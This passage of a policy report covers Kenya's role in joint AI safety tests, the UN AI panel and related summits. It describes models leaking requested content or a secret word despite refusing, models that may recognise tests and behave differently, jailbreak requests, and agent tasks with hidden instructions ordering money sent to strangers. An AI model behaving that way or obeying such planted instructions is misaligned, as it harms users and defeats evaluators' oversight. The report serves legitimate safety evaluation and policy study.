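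The membership list supports Fudan's prediction. Seven members of BRICS have signed the WAICO agreement, including Brazil, South Africa and Ethiopia, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37 named signatories. Neither are Nigeria, Rwanda or Uganda. These countries disagree about China and have very different economies, so they are unlikely to agree on everything. They could more easily agree on a narrow demand, such as safety tests in local languages or advance notice before a provider cuts off a country.

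Coordination of this kind would let low-income countries choose partners for each issue without accepting a larger power's whole programme. But it takes a lot of staff. Brazil can send separate teams to Geneva, Shanghai and Washington, while Mozambique may have to send the same two officials to all three. Kenya is already both a founding member of WAICO and a member of the mostly Western network of AI safety institutes.

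## Kenya's seat in the network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes has a published record of its finished work and who did it, which WAICO still lacks. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, is the only African member and the only one that isn't rich. Its experience is therefore the best available test of whether membership in a network of experts gives a poorer country any influence.

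### How Kenya joined

In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Two signatories, Germany and Italy, were potential members of the planned network. In September, US cabinet secretaries Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would take the last place instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

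Diplomacy probably played a part in Kenya's selection. The United States was the network's first chair, and President Biden had hosted Kenya's president, William Ruto, on a state visit the same month as the Seoul meeting. If that explains the choice, other African governments will find it hard to follow Kenya's example, because a research institute cannot build good relations with Washington by doing good research.

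Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the launch in San Francisco that November, as KBC reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. A body that the network's reports call Kenya AISI has since handled the technical work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that it has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record of computing power for testing. Its budget and staff numbers do not appear to be public. The same four Kenyans contributed to both tests in which Kenya is recorded as taking part, while Singapore had twelve contributors to each.

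### What the network can decide

The network has no authority over developers. It can't make them delay or fix a model, and each government decides what its own institute is for, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* explains. Members can agree on how to test models, and their governments may then use the results. So even with an equal vote, Kenya would have a say in how models are tested but not in whether they are released.

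China is not a member, although Chinese companies publish many of the open models that Africans use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* listed China's inclusion, membership tiers and a secretariat as open questions shortly before the launch. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that a Beijing safety institute helped write, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) prefer a system centred on the United Nations.

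The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" in its mission statement. Late in 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes a narrower job, but it fits the members' earlier work, because they ran their joint tests mainly to improve testing methods.

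### The three joint tests

| Test | Models | Weights | Who ran the main tests | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Open | Singapore | Judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | One closed, one open | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Wrote ten tasks, translated the test into Kiswahili, judged and analysed the results |

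#### The pilot

Three institutes tested Meta's largest open model on three standard sets of questions. The American team ran one set in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The published account doesn't describe the "input" that other members gave, so there is no sign that any African helped interpret the results in African languages.

Although anyone could download this model, few could run it, because it needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. That requires eleven H100 chips, which would cost about $149 an hour at the average African price.

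#### The language test

The second test measured whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute designed and ran it. The team took about 700 English requests from existing test sets and, with the other institutes' help, translated them into nine more languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

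Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People from the participating institutes then judged the same answers, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the model. On average, 85.1% of one tested model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were judged acceptable. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The tested models were weakest against jailbreaking, and in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of them gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking requests.

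The automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%). Kiswahili was not among the six, but it had one of the larger gaps between the two models, up to 31 percentage points, so a hospital in Mombasa might get a much safer chatbot by choosing one model over the other. The hospital could not have learned from the report which model was safer, because Vij and colleagues kept the models' individual results anonymous.

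Kenya's team wrote the Kiswahili analysis. They found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some refusals, the model still gave some or all of what was requested. For example, it would say that a request was illegal after giving some of the steps, or say that it would not reveal a secret word and then reveal it. The automated judge also missed plain refusals, including one that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), an error that only someone who knows Kiswahili would catch.

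The test had clear limits. Most results came from a single run, few people checked each language, and some requests did not suit the settings they were translated for. For example, part of the material came from Japan, so the Telugu version included a question about the parentage of someone in Yokohama.

#### The agent test

The third test concerned agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The British institute led a part on cybersecurity. Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi replaced Malay and Cantonese.

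Some tasks were open requests for the agent to do harm. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind was innocent but risky, such as a request to post some messages when one of them contained a password.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller, open one 23%. The failures include both unsafe behaviour and simple incompetence, since an agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution.

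Automated judging was much less reliable than in the language test. The two automated judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government relying on automated scores would therefore be most misled about the languages for which it has the fewest other tests.

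Kenya supplied ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks. France was the only other member to supply new tasks without leading a part of the test. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues count four members that shaped the test's design without leading a part of it, and Kenya is the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

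### Whether Kenya needed open weights

Kenya's team could have done all its recorded work without open weights. In the language test, Singapore ran the models and sent out the answers for people to judge, which it could have done just as well with a closed model through an API. In the agent test, one of the two models was closed, and Kenya's role was larger than before.

Open weights helped members that wanted to go beyond the shared plan. France repeated the agent test with a model run on its own computers and different instructions for the judge. Korea compared small and large versions of open models and found the larger ones usually passed more often. Both countries needed computing power as well as the weights.

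Open weights also give Kenya more freedom to repeat the language test than Adan and colleagues suggest. Kenya has no documented right to repeat it, as they note, but its team hardly needs one, because Singapore put the requests and scoring tools online and both models can be downloaded. Gemma 2 27B takes 54 GB at 16 bits and fits on a single H100. Renting one for three hours, which should be ample for 700 requests, would cost about $41 at the African average price. A university in Uganda, where many people speak Kiswahili, could run the same test without belonging to the network.

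### What became of the results

The network made the most use of Kenya's findings. In the language test, the people judging answers could see the automated judge's verdicts, and the Japanese team warned that this might bias them. In the agent test, Singapore kept those verdicts on a separate sheet. It also used two automated judges instead of one, and asked people to record whether each output was in the right language, made sense and was free of invented content. Kenya's team had reported these kinds of faults in Kiswahili, but several other teams had reported them too, so the change was not due to Kenya alone. Still, a body of governments listened to Kenya's evidence and then tested for the faults it described.

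Developers' use of the results is harder to trace. Vij and colleagues listed lessons for developers, such as training and testing with material written in each language from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body of the leading AI developers, links to the report, so at least some people who advise those companies know of it. Most of the independent language studies lack even that evidence of industry attention. Still, no developer is known to have changed a model because of the Kiswahili findings.

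The tests have had no visible effect on Kenyan policy either. The national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 calls for "AI risk and safety mechanisms", according to the OECD, but the government published it in March 2025, only weeks after the first summary of the language test and months before the agent test. According to the International Science Council (2026), Kenya still had no dedicated AI law in early 2026 and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. An AI and robotics bill from 2023 would require licences, but Okolo and Raji report criticism that it lacks effective means of enforcement. Kenya AISI therefore has no domestic AI regulator to which it can report its findings. A bank or ministry could still use the ten fraud tasks to test an AI agent before letting it handle payments.

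### India and the advisers to the International AI Safety Report

India took a different route, announcing its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission and giving much of the work to universities and other partners around the country. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places the institute in a second wave of such bodies. India was not a member of the network during the joint tests, so other countries' institutes tested Hindi and Telugu without it. These were two of the languages in which automated judging worked worst.

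Kenya has a seat in the network but no documented chips. India had no seat, but its position is probably stronger. It has tens of thousands of subsidised chips, its institute can run whatever tests it chooses, and developers want access to its market.

The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report is more open to poor countries. Thirty countries each nominated an adviser for the January 2025 edition, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Rwanda is the only low-income country among the thirty. The advisers commented on drafts, but the writers decided the final text, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The panel gives Rwanda a hearing at very little cost. A Rwandan adviser who knew of a safety failure in Kinyarwanda could report it to the writers of a document that many governments read.

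Signatures on international declarations are easy to count, but they are a much poorer guide to who takes part. Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but only Kenya later joined the network. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not become founding members, and the last founding place went to Kenya, which had not signed. A signature shows that a government has publicly accepted a text, which its citizens can later hold it to, but it is not evidence that anyone in the country can test a model or that other governments will listen.

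### Token membership or training

Adan and colleagues make the most careful case that Kenya's membership is close to token. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers and models it runs on. They class Kenya's role in both tests as "extractive collaboration", in which Africans supply labour, data or limited ideas to work that others control. On this view, more invitations on the same terms would change little, because Kenya still could not decide what counts as a danger there and test for it.

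This label may be too harsh. Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running a model in any of the three tests, and it did much the same language work as Kenya. Perhaps both countries agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports can't settle this, and that "not documented" may only mean nobody wrote it down. They also count the ability to run tests as part of independence, so a member that runs none could hardly have scored well.

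One reply to the charge of tokenism is that people learn to test models through practice, and Kenya's progress supports this. Within five months its team went from judging answers to writing tasks and tools for agents, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Those skills will be useful if Kenya passes an AI law or if African governments set up a joint institute. Few African countries have officials who have done this work.

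Training justifies a junior role only if the role keeps growing. To make it grow, Adan and colleagues suggest that every member should lead at least one kind of task, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models and computing power. Members should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. Under these terms, Kenya could lead a fraud test in Kiswahili for very little money, since one rented chip can run a model of Gemma's size. A more basic obstacle is that, as of October 2026, the network had published no joint test since the one in July 2025, so Kenya's team had had no further chance to show what it could do.

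## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Kenya was unusual in belonging to such a group. In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations, such as the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

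The UN trade and development agency's figure of 118 countries counts those that signed none of seven documents on AI governance. A single signature was enough to exclude a country from the count, as with Rwanda, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Later statements of the figure overstate what it shows, because a country that signed none of the documents may still have discussed AI. Every UN member could do so in 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first AI resolutions. Yet in July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, cited the agency when it wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". allAfrica (2026) reported that in November Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the countries at a UN meeting in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He may have meant members of the 118 that had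 sent delegations.

The United Nations can easily solve the membership problem because all 193 member states already have a seat, but it would have more difficulty providing the computers, trained testers or influence over developers that many of them lack.

### What the General Assembly created

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It doesn't set rules or enforce standards (The Next Web, 2026).

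The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. This mandate gives it no power to make a developer test a model or delay a release. The first meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the Panel's 40 places, according to IT-Online. Guterres drew up a shortlist after an open call and a review. The South Centre (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. Members serve for three years. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

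Three panel members come from low-income countries: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Uganda and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso. They hold 7.5% of the places, which is slightly below low-income countries' 9% share of the world's population and far above their share of its data centres. But members serve as individuals, so their governments can't tell them what to argue. The membership list gives members' countries but not their employers, so it doesn't show how many work in the countries they are listed under.

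Developing countries had wanted a closer connection between governments and the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 of them, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc argued for a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution.

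A bloc of 134 countries has more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, so it could have passed its own text. The Assembly instead adopted the resolution by consensus, which gave the minority much more bargaining power. The bloc had a reason to compromise, since a panel that rich countries refused to fund or consult would have been of little use to it. Rich countries also had a good argument that governments that help run a scientific panel can suppress findings they dislike.

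### Who can assess an advanced model

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Most depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

Developers design most of the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some newer methods check a model's internal numerical values for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. Tests have also become less reliable, because a model may have memorised the answers during training or may recognise a test and behave differently. Building tests that avoid these problems costs much more than writing a list of questions.

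A seat at the United Nations doesn't help a low-income country much in assessing whether AI models are safe. A delegate from Burundi can ask OpenAI for its test results, but OpenAI may refuse, and if it agrees, Burundi may have nobody who can check them. Britain's AI Security Institute can at least run its own tests on the models that developers let it access.

The Panel describes the divide as one of capacity more than access. It divides capacity into infrastructure, skilled people, and the ability of public bodies to understand and regulate AI. Countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards. The Panel suggests national and regional safety institutes, and temporary postings that would give regulators technical experience. It also wants testing methods adapted to poorer countries, because tests designed elsewhere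 would miss, for example, an East African scam that uses local languages and mobile money.

The Panel sees open weights as giving users more independence but raising the risk of misuse. It rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as highest for closed models, but still "currently insufficient".

### The brief on "sovereign AI"

On 22 November the Panel published a more encouraging brief on building AI capacity. The Panel argued that countries don't need frontier models because they can develop systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models to local needs, "thus enabling sovereign AI" (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). It said teams could adapt open language models at modest cost using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

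The July report and the November brief are consistent if "sovereign" means control over a country's own systems. A health ministry in Uganda would have that control over an open model it adapted, and Sunbird AI has already done the technical work of adapting one, Qwen. The criticism in the July report that countries can't inspect or audit the systems they use applies mainly to closed models.

They fit less well if the word suggests independence, because the ministry would still need rented chips and a foreign developer's next model.

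The Panel also said that countries taking this route could avoid many AI risks if frontier models had effective guardrails before and during their use. That condition is demanding because developers and the governments that host them decide on those guardrails, and the July report found that most countries can't check them. Even if Uganda ran only small local models, a criminal could use a frontier model to attack a Ugandan bank and steal money. Adapting open models therefore helps countries use AI but doesn't protect them from other people's use of frontier models.

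The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* recommends tests that are cheap and well suited to poor countries. According to the brief, people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages, and a country can check whether this is true of its own languages by using test questions written with native speakers. African researchers have shown this repeatedly, and one of them, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, sits on the Panel. Their work has thus reached a body set up to inform governments.

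Open models can contribute to the UN process. The Panel only summarises existing research, so its Ugandan member can't report on how models behave in Luganda unless somebody has tested them. Published weights and cheap APIs let researchers run those tests even if their governments have no AI safety institute. The July report acknowledges that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, so researchers elsewhere have much to add.

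### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) cites higher figures from the UN's website of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count, most of the world's governments attended. The co-chairs' figures are the better ones to use because they are part of the meeting's official record, and the higher figures may include people who registered but did not come.

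Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which is how the main bloc of developing countries styles itself when China joins its statements. AI was "first and foremost, a development issue", it said, and the next divide would concern access to "the capacity to shape technology" and not just to the technology (Group of 77 and China (2026)). The group named four priorities:

1. permanent support for building capacity, including universities and regulators as well as training courses
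2. voluntary financing to pay for it
3. practical partnerships arising from the Dialogue
4. better coordination among UN bodies

The list does not include independent testing of advanced models. The group endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, transparency and human oversight, but added that countries need concrete help to put these principles into practice. This order of priorities makes sense for a government that has no testers, since a right to examine models is of little use without people who can exercise it. The risk is that a country could spend ten years building universities and data centres while companies release models that no outsider has properly tested.

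The co-chairs adopted much of the group's argument. The first point of agreement in their summary was that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). They also listed the gaps in computing power, data and skills, called for protecting human rights and children, and offered the United Nations as a place to coordinate. Summaries that almost everyone can accept tend to be general, and the co-chairs did not specify what each government or company should do.

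Participants were more divided on human rights than these points suggest. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements by the Group of 77, Japan or Türkiye, while the European Union and Australia stressed them. The statements also contained little about where governments should address threats to peace and security. EJIL: Talk! suggested that access to technology, together with the ability to govern it, was the subject on which the meeting could produce commitments.

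### The proposed fund

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The fund seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration from the November summit in Barbados named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres was still describing the fund as a proposal that day (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). A related UN network of 27 training and research centres in five regions already exists.

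Three billion dollars is a small sum by the AI industry's standards. The Panel reports that five American companies were investing about $650 billion a year in early 2026, much of it in data centres. At that rate, they spent $3 billion in less than two days. The sum would still be substantial for the recipients. An equal split among about 130 low- and middle-income countries would give each $23 million, enough to rent some 360 H100 chips for a year at the average world price in May.

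Safety tests like the imaginary Ugandan team's would need only a small part of this for computing, though salaries would quickly become the larger expense. The Panel's November brief suggests funding data, which many projects can reuse and which now receives the least investment. A set of dangerous requests in Kinyarwanda, for instance, would be useful for testing every new model.

The Group of 77 asked for voluntary financing, which donors can reduce or stop at any time. The fund would be more dependable if donors committed money for several years at a time and recipient countries could vote on how to spend it.

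### The General Assembly in September

By September AI had become one of the main subjects at the General Assembly. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the annual debate, said that 128 delegations had addressed it, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that the number was 135 countries, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The two men probably used different criteria, but both counts show a large increase.

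The Democratic Republic of Congo was the most prominent low-income country in the debate. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries must not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the Global Dialogue and the proposed fund.

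Congo was unusually well placed to make this argument because it is an elected member of the Security Council in 2026 and 2027. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can adopt measures that bind every state. But the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, can each veto such a measure. Congo can use its vote to help support or block a resolution, though its minerals may give it more bargaining power than its vote.

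Governments that wanted a larger say disagreed on how to use it. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models, and Pakistan and Nigeria worried that safety measures could keep technology from them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". President Trump, whose government has authority over most of the leading developers, called the risks a "hoax".

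### The Bridgetown summit

Mottley and Guterres held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Barbados is a high-income country, but with fewer than 300,000 people it has as little influence over a large developer as many much poorer countries do. The organisers did not plan to negotiate an agreement, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

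Guterres used the occasion to ask member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety arrangements and make them compatible with each other, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation.

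Sharing information about accidents could be the most useful part for countries without testers. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Outsiders got little such information after the July attack on Hugging Face. A bank in Malawi doesn't need chips to act on a warning that AI agents are exploiting a particular software flaw, but the warning must arrive in time and someone there must be able to fix the software.

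Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Since about 25 countries are low-income, at least three-quarters of them must have no such team.

The summit issued the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Berliner Zeitung described the declaration as a political appeal with no firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that the US or China had promised to join.

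#### Mottley's kill switch

Mottley made the most specific demand. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, and whether a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes to both, and said that the power to stop a service had to be a condition of buying it.

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers already has this switch because it can turn the servers off. A government buying a closed model could demand the switch in the contract, and a developer that wanted the sale might well agree. But neither method stops an agent that somebody abroad is using against a Barbadian bank, because nobody in Barbados bought that agent. Barbados would need the developer to detect the attack and shut the agent down, or a court that could make the developer pay. If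 the attacker were running downloaded weights, the developer couldn't shut the agent down.

In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. France can put this kind of pressure on developers through the European Union, but Barbados or Burundi could do so only together with many other countries.

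### Whether the programme increases reliance on large firms

Some critics think the UN is making countries more dependent on a few AI companies. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN condemns the power of those companies while urging countries to adopt AI quickly, which brings the companies more customers. A country may pay domestic firms to build data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. If technology companies support the proposed fund with computing credits, models and training, the recipients could become more dependent on those companies.

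This objection is most convincing when applied to the credits. A researcher who receives free time on one company's cloud builds her tools to work there, and when the credits run out she has to pay that company or rebuild the tools elsewhere. LINGUA Africa's language grants already include cloud credits from Microsoft and Google.

Defenders of the programme reasonably answer that waiting also has drawbacks, since a clinic that refuses foreign AI until its country can make its own may wait for decades. The Panel pointed out the danger of dependence and suggested regional computing, coalitions of countries and open-weight models as ways to reduce it. McNeil treats the fund as the Panel's solution, but the July report says only that financing from several sources, including the fund, "may help".

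Help in the form of credits for one company's closed model ties a university to that company. A university avoids this if it receives a cash grant that it can spend with any cloud company, on a model whose weights it has downloaded. McNeil accepts that the UN can't pass binding measures to redistribute control over AI, but it could set conditions for contributions to its own fund.

### Doubts about the Panel's independence

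A ministry that can't test AI models has to rely on other people's assessments of them, so the Panel's independence matters more to Malawi than to Britain. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the Panel has not shown how it manages outside interests. The July report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

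Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel's evidence relies heavily on test scores from developers or people close to them, even though the Panel warns against letting developers assess themselves. They add that the Panel was supposed to record scientific disagreements but mostly presents a broad consensus. They question why it gives so much more space to advanced models and catastrophes than to the harm existing systems already do.

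The UN replies that members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or the UN itself, and that candidates came through an open call and an independent review. That explains how members were chosen but doesn't rule out a conflict of interest afterwards. Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence of capture and don't doubt the members' integrity. Tucker's co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism doesn't come from people who wanted it to fail.

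Such a panel would also be hard to fill without people from industry, because companies employ many of the people who know the newest models best. It would be better to publish each member's interests and let members withdraw from particular chapters than to exclude people from industry. The reliance on developers' figures will continue while developers hold most of the data.

The Panel's place within the UN is another weak point. According to Oweke, member states did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is in that office anyway. This matters less than the release of a frontier model, but it suggests that even within the UN, governments don't always get the arrangement they negotiated.

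### Effects on developers and major powers

The UN documents, government statements and news reports described here include no example of a developer or major power changing a decision because of the Panel or the Dialogue. The process is new; the Panel first met in March 2026 and published its first findings that July. The companies that held back models that summer and autumn cited their own tests or policies, or orders from the US government.

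Michael Kratsios, who led the American government's delegation to an AI summit in Delhi in February, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Aletihad (2026). The United States nevertheless signed the summit's main statement, and organisers expected it to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, so it will take part in talks that commit it to little. China speaks in favour of the UN process while building the World AI Cooperation Organization, where it has more influence.

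The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were present when Kayikwamba Wagner addressed the Security Council. This gave Congo a more direct hearing with AI developers than any African safety researcher is known to have had. Neither company has announced a change in response.

The next formal opportunity is the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel will publish its next annual report in time for the meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade states to negotiate the framework he wanted within a year. The 134 developing countries have enough votes to pass a General Assembly resolution asking for independent tests before release, but the United States and China would still decide whether to impose those tests on the companies under their authority.
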